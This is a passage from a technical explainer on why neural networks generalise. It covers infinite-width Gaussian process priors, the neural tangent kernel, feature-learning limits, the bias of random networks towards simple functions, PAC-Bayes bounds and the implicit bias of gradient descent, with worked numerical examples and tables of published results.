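| Hidden layers | Correlation with relu | Correlation with shifted relu |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
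| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

After ten layers of shifted relu, observing the value 1 at x raises the expected value at x′ only to about 0.05. The two outputs have the same sign with probability 0.51, compared with 0.86 for ordinary relu. As the network gets deeper, the possible labellings of any fixed list of inputs become closer to equally probable. In the limit the prior over labellings is uniform, and learning from examples is impossible. Louis described a near-uniform prior for deep networks with S-shaped units, which fits this pattern.

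If the units have adjustable biases, changing the biases can cancel the shift exactly, so the two architectures can represent the same functions. Their priors differ only in how often each function comes up, and counting the functions each network can compute would not reveal this difference.

Zero-mean activation functions can still work well in ordinary use. The S-shaped function tanh has mean zero, yet Lee and colleagues got 98.79% accuracy on MNIST from a tanh process with a single hidden layer. Inputs lose correlation only as depth increases, and those that start close together lose it slowly. With shifted relu, the correlation between two inputs takes about 14 layers to fall from 0.99 to roughly 0.5. Biases also affect correlation, and Lee and colleagues describe deep tanh networks in which large shared biases drive every correlation towards 1.

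Dunbar and Aaronson also rely on an approximation that drops small finite-width corrections. For most activation functions, they expect that the width must grow exponentially with depth to keep the remaining corrections small enough. Their result is strong evidence about very wide networks, but it is risky to apply it to a deep network of ordinary width.

### From random networks to trained ones

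In the infinite-width limit, untrained networks provably have an explicit prior over functions, with a computable kernel, if their architecture and weight distribution meet the conditions. A counting argument could in principle use this prior as a measure, at least for properties that depend only on the outputs at a specified list of inputs.

The Gaussian process result describes many random draws of the weights with the inputs held fixed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) contrasts this with studying one particular network on random inputs. The derivation also does not involve gradient descent. Lee and colleagues found that wide trained networks performed much like the Gaussian process, but left open whether SGD approximates Bayesian inference.

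The limit also does not guarantee anything about a network of a given finite width. Matthews and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with Bayesian networks that had three hidden layers of 50 units, using six small datasets. The two agreed closely on five. On the sixth, about the water resistance of yacht hulls, their predictions differed, and the finite network's were better.

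## Training in the infinite-width limit, and where real networks depart from it

In the infinite-width limit, random networks follow a Gaussian process, and an exact formula gives the function that gradient descent produces from each random start. The formula involves a second kernel besides K, and the two kernels generally differ, so training an infinitely wide network is usually not the same as sampling from its Bayesian posterior.

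### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose gradient descent takes a small step that raises a network's output at one input, x′. Other inputs use the same weights, so the output at x moves too. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied the quantity that determines how far it moves. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is

Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ × ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ,

where the sum runs over all the weights. It is large when the outputs at x and x′ respond strongly, and in the same direction, to the same weights.

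If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, a small step of size η changes the output at x by about

−η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training examples. This holds for any network, but Θ normally depends on the current weights, so it is random at the start and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that both complications disappear as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. Θ then starts at a value that depends only on the inputs, the depth, the activation function and the initial variances, and it stays there throughout training. Their proof assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes relu, but they thought this assumption was probably unnecessary.

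The kernel is easy to work out for the earlier network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = √(2/n) × [a₁ relu(w₁·x) + … + aₙ relu(wₙ·x)].

The derivative with respect to an outgoing weight aᵢ is √(2/n) relu(wᵢ·x), so the outgoing weights together contribute K(t), the Gaussian process kernel. The derivative with respect to wᵢ is √(2/n) aᵢx if unit i is active and zero otherwise. For two inputs of length 1 at angle t, a unit is active on both with probability (π − t)/2π, so the incoming weights contribute (π − t) cos t/π. The total is

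Θ(t) = K(t) + (π − t) cos t/π.

For identical inputs both parts are 1, so Θ = 2. At 60 degrees they are 0.609 and 0.333, so Θ is about 0.942.

If the training set contains two inputs 60 degrees apart, the average of their errors shrinks at a rate proportional to 2 + 0.942, and the difference between their errors shrinks at a rate proportional to 2 − 0.942. The network therefore learns what the two labels have in common almost three times as fast as what distinguishes them. Jacot and colleagues showed more generally that training fits the largest principal components of the kernel first, and they took this as a reason to stop training early.

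### Why the weights barely move

A wide network can fit the data with tiny coordinated changes to its weights because it has so many of them. Suppose the only training example is x, with label 1, and the network's initial output at x is f₀. Gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient of the output, which has squared length Θ(x, x) = 2. Changing the output by 1 − f₀ therefore takes a move of length |1 − f₀|/√2, however many hidden units there are. The root-mean-square length over random initializations is 1.

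With 10,000 hidden units and two coordinates per input, the network has 30,000 weights of typical size 1. The weight vector starts about 173 units from the origin, and training moves it by about 1, so a single weight typically changes by about 0.006. The hidden units' initial contributions to the output have random signs and mostly cancel, whereas the changes from training all push the output in the same direction and add up.

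Over such a short distance, the output is almost exactly linear in the weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀).

A network linearized in its parameters is still a nonlinear function of the input. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proved that, for squared error and a step size below a critical value, the gap between the network and its linearized version shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. The bound holds throughout training. In the paper's experiments, the gap grew with the size of the training set, so larger datasets needed wider networks.

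### The distribution of trained networks

Let Θ_S be the table of NTK values between the training inputs and Θ(x) the list of values between x and each training input. Define the coefficients c(x) = Θ_S⁻¹Θ(x). After full training on squared error, an infinitely wide network computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + c(x)ᵀ(y − f₀(S)),

where y lists the training outputs and f₀(S) lists the network's initial outputs on the training inputs. So the trained function is the initial random function plus a correction that makes it fit the data.

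Only f₀ varies from run to run, and it is Gaussian. An ensemble of networks trained from different random weights is therefore also a Gaussian process, with

mean(x) = c(x)ᵀy,

cov(x, x′) = K(x, x′) − c(x)ᵀk(x′) − k(x)ᵀc(x′) + c(x)ᵀK_S c(x′),

where k(x) lists the values of K between x and the training inputs. The noiseless Bayesian posterior has the same form, but with c(x) = K_S⁻¹k(x). K describes how initial outputs vary together, while Θ describes how training spreads a correction from one input to others.

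In the 60-degree example, the network observes f(x) = 1 and has to predict f(x′). The coefficient is 0.942/2, or about 0.471, so the trained output at x′ is

0.471 + f₀(x′) − 0.471 f₀(x).

The trained ensemble's output at x′ has mean 0.471 and variance 1 − 2 × 0.471 × 0.609 + 0.471², or about 0.648. The Bayesian posterior has mean 0.609 and variance 0.629. The probability of a positive output at x′ is 0.78 under the posterior and 0.72 under the trained ensemble. The Bayesian coefficients always give the smallest possible variance, so the ensemble's variance is at least as large as the posterior's at every input.

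Lee and colleagues (2019) checked the formulas on 100 trained networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units. The spread of the outputs followed the predictions throughout training and ended up similar to that of the Bayesian posterior, but noticeably different. They concluded that full training does not sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model. They noted a possible exception when Θ is a multiple of K, as in a network with no biases and the identity as its activation function.

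### How to make training Bayesian

Training only the last layer does sample the posterior, but it leaves the hidden layers random. The hidden weights contribute nothing to the tangent kernel, so it reduces to K, and the coefficient in the example becomes 0.609.

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) gives a way to train every layer and still get posterior samples. The initial function has kernel K, but training changes it according to the neural tangent kernel Θ, which also includes the contribution of the earlier layers. The method adds to each network a random function with kernel Θ − K that stays fixed during training, so the sum starts with the same kernel that governs its training. The trained result is an exact posterior sample, but for a prior with kernel Θ instead of the network's own function prior.

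The table shows what each procedure gives at x′ in the example.

| Procedure | Mean | Variance | Probability of a positive output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior under the network's own prior | 0.609 | 0.629 | 0.78 |
| Train outgoing weights only | 0.609 | 0.629 | 0.78 |
| Train both layers | 0.471 | 0.648 | 0.72 |
| Train incoming weights only | 0.333 | 0.705 | 0.65 |
| Train both layers, with the added random function | 0.471 | 1.556 | 0.65 |

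Using different step sizes for the two layers can produce any mean between 0.333 and 0.609. Where the code applies the factor √(2/n) also matters. Most software builds it into the outgoing weights by giving them a variance of 2/n, which doesn't change the distribution of random functions. But if all weights then share one step size, the incoming weights' share of the tangent kernel vanishes as n grows, and this network does sample the posterior. Deeper networks generally don't, because the weights between hidden layers still contribute to the kernel.

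*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 forum post on this theory's relevance to AI alignment, treats the NTK as the kernel of the network's prior. This gives the right mean for trained networks, but it gives the right spread only with an addition like the one He and colleagues proposed.

### Fixed features

The features of a network are the values its hidden layers compute from an input. In the NTK limit, training changes each feature by an amount that shrinks to zero as width grows, so it doesn't change how similar two inputs' features are in the last hidden layer. Aitchison (2019) pointed out in *Why bigger is not always better* that infinitely wide Bayesian networks have the same limitation.

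This is hard to reconcile with pretraining, in which people train a network on a large general dataset and reuse its hidden layers for another task. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that in the NTK limit, reusing pretrained hidden layers with a new output layer is no better than starting from random ones, even if training continues on the whole network. They illustrated this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. In the NTK limit, the lists for American cities and states were essentially random, but in an infinitely wide network that could learn features, the cities separated from the states.

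### Maximal-update scaling

An infinitely wide network can still learn features if its output is scaled differently. Suppose the output of the example network is divided by a further √n, so that it becomes √2/n times the sum over hidden units. The initial output then shrinks to zero as the network widens. For the output to reach a label of 1, the average contribution of a hidden unit has to change by a fixed amount instead of a vanishing one, so the features must change. For this to happen in a fixed number of steps, the step size has to grow in proportion to n.

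Yang and Hu extended this idea to deep networks. Their maximal-update scaling lets every layer change as much as possible without making the outputs diverge. They also classified the scalings in which the weights' multipliers, initial variances and step size are powers of the width. Every stable limit in which the function changes during training either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem covers networks that use tanh or a smooth version of relu and are trained for a number of steps that does not grow with width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends both kinds of limit to adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size during training.

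In every feature-learning limit of this family, the network starts as the zero function and then evolves deterministically, so all random initializations lead to the same function. Yang and Hu describe this as incompatible with any Bayesian perspective, because there is no longer a distribution of random functions to condition on the data.

No rule that uses only the prior over labellings and the training labels could predict the results of training under both scalings. Dividing all outputs by √n does not change their signs, so if the label is the sign of the output, the two scalings have exactly the same prior over labellings, and the same Bayesian posterior, at every finite width. But as the width grows, training under one scaling gives networks that keep their initial features and differ from run to run, while training under the other gives networks that learn features and all agree.

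### Depth relative to width

How close a finite network is to the Gaussian process depends on its depth as well as its width. In a relu network without biases, given the previous layer's outputs, all the units in a layer receive Gaussian sums with the same variance V. In the infinite-width limit, V is 1 for an input of length 1. At width n, each hidden layer multiplies V by an average of n independent random terms. Each term has mean 1 and variance 5, so the average has mean 1 and variance 5/n.

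The multipliers in different layers are independent. After L hidden layers, the mean of V is still 1, but the mean of V² is

(1 + 5/n)ᴸ ≈ e^(5L/n).

How far a network departs from the limit depends on the ratio of its depth to its width. With 10 layers of 1,000 units, the mean of V² is about 1.05. With 100 layers of 100 units, it is about 130, because a few random networks have enormous outputs, although most have very small ones. Enlarging the network to 1,000 layers of 1,000 units does not bring it closer to the limit, because the ratio stays the same. The mean is then about 147.

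The tangent kernel has the same problem. The last layer's contribution to Θ(x, x) is exactly V, so in a deep, narrow network the kernel varies greatly between random initializations. A formula that assumes one fixed kernel can therefore be badly wrong before training begins.

### Kernels against finite networks

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues compared finite networks with their infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10. They first trained the finite networks with small steps and no explicit penalty on the weights. They then added common techniques that weaken the match with a fixed kernel or enlarge the dataset: larger steps, a penalty on large weights, early stopping, and shifted and mirrored copies of the images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last column is for the Gaussian process kernel with extra copies of the images and some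 preprocessing.

| Architecture | Finite, basic | NTK | Gaussian process | Finite, with techniques | Gaussian process, extra pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.82 | 58.05 | 58.61 | 67.43 | 62.40 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.68 | 66.64 | 66.69 | 83.01 | 73.23 |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.26 | 76.97 | 78.0 | 86.45 | 84.82 |

A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image, and pooling averages the results over all positions. Without the extra techniques, the kernels were more accurate than the finite networks in two of the three architectures, partly because a kernel predicts with the mean of infinitely many runs, which removes the noise left over from f₀. Averaging 64 fully connected networks raised their accuracy to about 58.1%, level with the kernels, but averaging pooled convolutional networks gave about 84%, well above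 the kernels in the same setting.

The two kernels score almost the same, so the mismatch between training and the Bayesian posterior makes little difference to accuracy here, though the kernels may still make different predictions. Once the finite networks use the usual techniques, they are more accurate than both kernels in all three rows.

Larger kernel computations have narrowed the gap. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) expanded the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold with altered copies of its images and reached 91.2% accuracy, then a record for a pure kernel method. On synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, the kernels' error fell as a power of the number of examples, up to five million. So models with fixed features can classify images quite well and improve steadily with more data.

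### When learned features help

The two methods differ much more on other tasks, such as learning a staircase function. This is a sum of products in which each term adds an input to the one before, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. With 30 inputs there are 4,060 possible products of three, and a kernel that treats all inputs alike gives each product the same prior variance, so it needs a lot of data to find the right one. A network that has already learned that x₁x₂ matters has only 28 ways to add a third input.

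In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained networks on functions of this kind. With more than about 1,000 training examples, the networks' test error was orders of magnitude below that of their NTKs. On CIFAR-10, a wide convolutional network improved at about the same rate as its NTK up to about 10,000 examples.

They also tested whether the amount of feature learning predicts how well a network generalises, and mostly found that it doesn't. On CIFAR-10, the NTK changed about as much with shuffled labels as with the true ones, although nothing learned from shuffled labels can carry over to new images. On staircase functions, the true labels initially seemed to produce more change, but rescaling the network's output removed this difference and left the test error largely unaffected.

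This is evidence against using the size of the change to measure its value. It does not show that learned features are unnecessary, since the large advantage over the NTK on staircase functions still needs an explanation. Most plausibly, feature learning helps much more when the initial kernel suits the task badly than when it already fits.

### Bayesian networks that learn features

Recent work suggests that Bayesian inference, like gradient descent, can learn features rather than keep them fixed. *Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) studies very wide Bayesian networks in which the penalty for misfitting the data grows in proportion to the width and the outputs are divided by √n, as in the feature-learning example above.

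In the ordinary limit, a hidden layer whose kernel differs noticeably from K is exponentially improbable in the width, and a fixed amount of data cannot overcome that. When the penalty for errors grows just as fast, the two can compete. The posterior probability of a set of outputs h is then roughly e^(−n × cost), up to a constant in the cost, where

cost(h) = misfit(h) + the minimum over κ of [½ hᵀκ⁻¹h + I(κ)].

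Here κ is a possible kernel for the last hidden layer, and I(κ) measures how rare it is among random networks. The posterior concentrates on a rarer kernel if that kernel makes the data sufficiently easier to fit. Papagiannouli and colleagues proved that the best kernel under this trade-off differs from the original one whenever the training outputs are not all zero. Their calculations also matched the behaviour of moderately wide finite networks, though the experiments used only one hidden layer.

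A large dataset can have a similar effect to strengthening the data as the width grows. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) describes two ways to get feature learning in this kind of theory. One is to shrink the outgoing weights as one over the width, and the other is to let the width and the number of examples grow together. But according to *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), networks whose width is proportional to the number of examples learn features only to a limited extent and are equivalent to well-tuned kernels. Richer feature learning becomes possible when the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights.

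These results also show how a good approximation to the prior can give a bad approximation to the posterior. The Gaussian process describes typical random networks well, but networks that fit a large, informative dataset are extremely untypical. In that region, the finite network's prior can have a quite different shape from the Gaussian process.

### A first approximation or a different learner

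Commenters under *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* disagreed about whether it matters that the NTK lacks learned features. One view was that a theory of generalisation does not need to reproduce a network's internal parts. On this view, a prior over functions that predicted the same outputs as the network would be a useful account of learning even if it left out features, and the NTK might be a first approximation to such a prior. The opposing view was that learned features are a large part of why trained networks work, so the NTK describes a weaker learner.

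The first view has good support in small image tasks. Wide networks trained with small steps follow the formulas closely, and the kernels' accuracy is often within a few points of the networks'. But the view is difficult to extend to pretrained models. In the NTK limit, pretraining does not help with a new task that has a new output layer, and a small correction to that limit can add only a small benefit. Yang and Hu's classification adds to the difficulty, because it rules out any infinite-width limit in their family that follows a slightly nonlinear version of the kernel equation. For pretrained models, the NTK limit is better regarded as a different learner.

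That is evidence against fixed kernels, but not necessarily against the function prior of a finite network. The Bayesian results show that conditioning this prior on enough data can also change the features. Gradient descent could therefore differ greatly from both infinite-width kernels and still find roughly the same functions as guess and check.

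## How strongly the prior favours simple functions

Guess and check can explain generalisation only if the functions that generalise well have most of the prior probability among those that fit the training data. The usual reason to expect this is that random weights tend to produce simple functions and the patterns in real data are often simple. To test this, researchers need a way to measure simplicity.

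### Description length

A network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, has 128 possible input combinations. If its one output is also 0 or 1, listing the outputs in a fixed order turns any function into a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The function that copies the last input becomes 0101…01, which a very short program can print. For a string of coin flips, there is usually no better method than writing the whole string into the program.

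The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Most strings are complex because there are too few short programs to print them all. Fewer than 2¹¹⁸ programs are shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand 128-bit strings can be compressed by more than ten bits.

The value of K depends on the programming language. As Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) explain in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, switching languages changes K by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. This constant is negligible for very long strings but may matter for strings of 128 bits. A worse problem is that no algorithm can compute K for every string.

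Researchers therefore use compression as a stand-in. The Lempel-Ziv method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything that came before. The string 0101…01 has three words: 0, 1 and the rest, which repeats the beginning. In the version that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, the complexity of a 128-bit string is seven times the average number of words from reading it forwards and backwards. The alternating string therefore scores 21. A constant string scores 7 by definition.

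### The exponential bound

Suppose a random network computes the function f with probability 1/1,024. Given the architecture and the weight distribution, a program could in principle run through all weight settings, rounded to some finite precision, and work out the probability of every function. It could then give the more probable functions shorter codewords. A standard code gives f a codeword of 1 − log₂ P(f) bits, which is 11 here. These 11 bits and a description of the network are enough to reconstruct f, so f can't be very complex. In general,

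P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c),

where c does not depend on f. It includes the length of the network's description, which is short for a standard architecture with Gaussian weights.

Dingle and colleagues turn this into a practical rule by replacing K with a computable measure K̃:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) − b).

This last step is an assumption, not a theorem. The constants a and b absorb c and the peculiarities of the chosen measure. One can either estimate a from the number of possible outputs and their highest complexity and set b to zero by default, or fit both constants to samples. The bound is sensitive to small errors in a. At a complexity of 100, changing a from 1 to 0.8 raises the bound by a factor of about a million.

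The rule is only an upper bound, so a simple function can be very improbable, even though a probable function has to be simple. XOR, for example, is simple, but a single threshold unit cannot compute it. In the supplement to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues give a similar example for a deep network with five binary inputs. The function that outputs 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal has a simple list of outputs, 1001 repeated eight times, but it never came up in 100 million random draws.

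A universal computer fed random programs also has a lower bound on each output's probability, because the shortest program for that output is itself one of the possible inputs. Weights are not programs, so this argument fails for networks. However, *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs with probabilities far below the upper bound come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs can't have much total probability.

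The bound doesn't prove that networks favour simple functions. A uniform prior, which gives every function probability 2⁻¹²⁸, also satisfies it, since no 128-bit string is much more complex than 128 bits. The argument also gives little reason to expect simple outputs when the map from inputs to outputs is itself complex. Dingle and colleagues tested a map built from a random 32-by-32 matrix. Over half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but those outputs weren't especially simple. This is a reason for caution about fine-tuning, because a description of the map would have to include all the pretrained weights.

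### Sampling random networks

Whether ordinary networks have the bias is therefore a question for experiments. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion settings of the weights for their network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers. With a uniform prior, they would almost certainly never have seen the same function twice. In fact, some functions came up again and again, and the probability of a function was roughly

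P = 1/(88.7 × rank),

where the most frequent function has rank 1. That function has a probability of about 1%, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ under a uniform prior. If the formula holds for every rank, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The samples can only confirm the first ten or so, and the rest is extrapolation.

All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. They also tended to have short Boolean formulas and outputs that seldom changed when one input was flipped. Valle Pérez and colleagues then tested a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. There are far too many possible labellings of 1,000 images to estimate their probabilities by counting repeats, so they sampled 250 labellings and estimated the probability of each from the corresponding Gaussian process. Again, the simpler labellings were more probable.

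A typical random network need not be simple, even though the prior strongly favours each simple function. According to the formula above, the ten billion most probable functions together have only about 26% of the probability. Most draws would produce a function too rare ever to turn up again.

### The chaotic regime

The total probability of the functions at a given level of complexity depends on how many there are and how probable each one is. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel and all levels are about equally likely.

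A slightly weaker bias gives a very different result. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−0.9K), a single function of complexity 20 is about 10²⁷ times as probable as a single function of complexity 120. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions of complexity 120, so a random network is about a thousand times as likely to compute one of them as to compute a function of complexity 20.

Mingard and colleagues tested this with tanh networks of ten hidden layers. When the weights are large, tanh is nearly a step function, and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs are almost unrelated. In this regime, which physicists call chaotic, deep networks have the near-uniform prior that Louis described. Without biases, the regime begins when σ_w, the standard deviation of the weights multiplied by the square root of the width, exceeds 1. With relu, larger weights mostly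 rescale the output, and the prior hardly changes.

At σ_w = 1, random networks were about equally likely to compute functions of any level of complexity. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but nearly all random networks computed complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, using 1,000 random starts for each target function. The chaotic networks made many more errors on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. In a related test with 100 training inputs, the networks with σ_w = 1 found only functions with a complexity below about 70, and those with σ_w = 8 found only functions above that level. Fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also generalised worse as σ_w and depth increased.

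This is better evidence than a correlation across existing networks, because the experimenters deliberately changed the bias without changing which functions the network could represent. But σ_w also sets where gradient descent starts and how large its first steps are, so the prior may not explain the whole difference.

### Activation functions and architecture

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for simplicity bias in a wider range of untrained networks. They mostly used networks with two real-valued inputs, evaluated each on a grid of points and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture. They measured how much fine detail the picture had, once using waves and once using polynomials, and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

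ReLU networks produced smooth pictures at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine or Gaussian-shaped activations, the pictures became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Width did not affect complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as attention does, increased complexity.

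Teney and colleagues also built a network whose weights were the strengths of waves of different frequencies. With random weights, the network produced something like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the trained network was practically useless on new inputs.

A preference for simple functions can also hurt generalisation. In one task, the network received a list of integers from 0 to 15 and had to judge whether dividing their sum by M left a remainder of at most M/2. ReLU networks learned the rule for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, where the label changes more often as the sum grows, they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new lists. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions once Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of the values entering each activation.

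In another task, both a handwritten digit and a band of colour predicted the label during training. Networks with the strongest preference for simplicity relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest in networks with a preference for intermediate complexity. So even when the prior favours simple functions, it may not favour the one the developers intended.

### From prior mass to a guarantee

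If the correct function has a high enough prior probability p, guess and check will provably generalise. It needs at most 1/p draws on average to find a function that fits the training data, because the correct function always fits and each draw has probability p of producing it.

Suppose it considers N candidates. A candidate with a true error rate above e gets n random training examples right with probability at most (1 − e)ⁿ, which is less than e⁻ᵉⁿ if the base is written as exp: that is, exp(−en). The chance that any bad candidate passes is therefore at most N × exp(−en). To keep this below d, it is enough to have

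n ≥ [ln N + ln(1/d)]/e.

Setting N = 1/p gives the number of examples needed. With p = 2⁻²⁰, e = 0.1 and d = 0.05, this is (13.9 + 3.0)/0.1, or about 170.

This calculation is not quite rigorous, because the number of draws is random and may well exceed 1/p. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a version that accounts for this, with 3 ln(2/d) in place of ln(1/d). This version requires about 250 examples.

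Neither formula contains the number of weights. A network may be able to compute 2¹²⁸ functions, but for this purpose it behaves like a learner choosing from about 1/p, or a million, hypotheses. With a uniform prior, p would be 2⁻¹²⁸ and the simpler formula would require about 917 examples, about seven times the number of distinct inputs.

Buzaglo and colleagues also show why p can be fairly large in a wide network. Suppose a small network with 10 inputs and 3 hidden units computes the correct labels. The learner has 100 hidden units, no biases, and weights drawn uniformly from 16 values that include zero. It computes the same function whenever three of its units have the same weights as the small network's units and the other 97 have outgoing weights of zero, whatever their incoming weights. This fixes 30 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, each of which takes the required value with probability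 2⁻⁴, so p is at least 2⁻⁵²⁰. Their guarantee then requires about 3,700 examples for the same e and d. If each of the 2⁴⁴⁰⁰ settings of the 1,100 weights counted as a separate, equally likely hypothesis, it would require about 30,500.

The prior favours functions that a narrow network can compute. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes that narrow networks are closely related to short programs, because small networks can encode small logic circuits, but the two are not quite the same.

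### PAC-Bayes bounds

Nobody usually knows p for a real task. PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average error of functions drawn from a distribution such as the posterior, can avoid it by using P(S), the prior probability of fitting the whole training set. Valle Pérez and colleagues used the following version for two classes. With m training examples and probability at least 1 − d,

−ln(1 − average error) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/d)]/(m − 1).

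P(S) is at least p, since the correct function fits the training set. They divided the ten classes of each dataset into two groups of five and estimated P(S) from the Gaussian process. The table compares the bounds with the errors of networks they trained by SGD on 10,000 images. Both are in per cent, and guessing would give an error of 50%.

| Dataset | Convolutional, error | Convolutional, bound | Fully connected, error | Fully connected, bound |
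|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 16.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0 | 48.5 | 34.1 | 51.8 |

The bounds put the datasets in roughly the right order, and they rose with the errors when some labels were replaced with random ones. They are informative for MNIST but guarantee almost nothing for CIFAR-10. The bounds for convolutional networks imply a P(S) of about 2^(−0.21m) on MNIST and 2^(−0.96m) on CIFAR-10, compared with 2⁻ᵐ for a uniform prior.

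The theorem covers functions drawn from the posterior, so applying it to SGD requires assuming that SGD samples functions in a similar way. The results also depend on the weight variance. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used the much smaller variances they had measured in trained networks, the bounds rose above 50%.

### Simple by which measure?

None of these guarantees involves simplicity. A prior concentrated on a few very complicated functions would work just as well if the correct function were one of them. Sterkenburg and colleagues object on similar grounds to explanations that appeal to the simplicity of individual models. Classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, but no theorem connects it to the simplicity of a single model.

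The sampling experiments partly answer this, because they connect low complexity to high prior probability, for which there is a theorem. But the answer still depends on assuming that real targets have the kind of simplicity the prior favours, because no learner does better than chance on unseen inputs when averaged over all 2¹²⁸ possible targets.

The usual measures of complexity capture this preference only roughly. The parity function, which indicates whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, has a one-line description, but Mingard and colleagues found that networks can do worse than chance on it. Conversely, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that networks generalised on some functions with the maximum Lempel-Ziv score, perhaps because those functions had structure that the compression did not detect. The score also depends on the order of the inputs.

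*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has some input on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. About 37% of Boolean functions on long inputs have no such input, so the result can't be explained by nearly all functions having one. The function that returns the first bit is among those without one. It is about as simple as a program can be, but it has prior probability zero, and the paper predicts that transformers should be effectively unable to learn it.

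The claim that the prior favours simple functions has content only when simplicity is measured independently of the prior, as it was in these experiments. If "simple" just means "probable under the network's prior", the claim is trivially true. One could reply that networks have their own notion of simplicity, which program length only approximates. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any actual predictor corresponds to some computable measure of description length. But that measure would also have to be specified independently of the prior for the claim to have content.

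Most of the experiments used seven binary inputs, two real-valued inputs or small sets of pictures. The largest model Teney and colleagues tested was GPT-2, a language model with 12 transformer blocks. They drew random weights 1,000 times and had each untrained model generate 100 tokens (units of text). The sequences were relatively compressible, and changing the activation function had broadly the same effect as in small networks. This shows that an untrained transformer tends to repeat itself, but it does not measure the prior probability of anything a trained language model does.

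## The preferences of gradient descent itself

Gradient descent can favor some functions over others, in addition to the preferences already in the function prior. This is called its implicit bias, and it is clearest in models simple enough that one can work out by hand which solution training reaches.

### The smallest exact fit

Suppose a linear model with two weights has a single training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and target 5. Any weights with

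w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

fit it exactly. With squared error, the slopes for w₁ and w₂ are always in the ratio 1 to 2, because the inputs are. Gradient descent from (0, 0) therefore moves straight towards (1, 2) and stops there. This path meets the line of exact fits at a right angle, so (1, 2) is the exact fit closest to the origin. More generally, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, gradient descent from zero on a least-squares problem with many exact solutions finds the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. From any other start it goes to the nearest exact fit, as it did in the shop-receipt example.

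"Nearest" here assumes Euclidean distance. Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. If we instead limit the largest change to any single weight, the best step changes both weights equally, and training from zero ends at (5/3, 5/3). If we limit the sum of the absolute changes, the best step changes only w₂, which has the steeper slope, and training ends at (0, 2.5). For a new input (1, 0), the three methods predict 1, 1.67 and 0, respectively.

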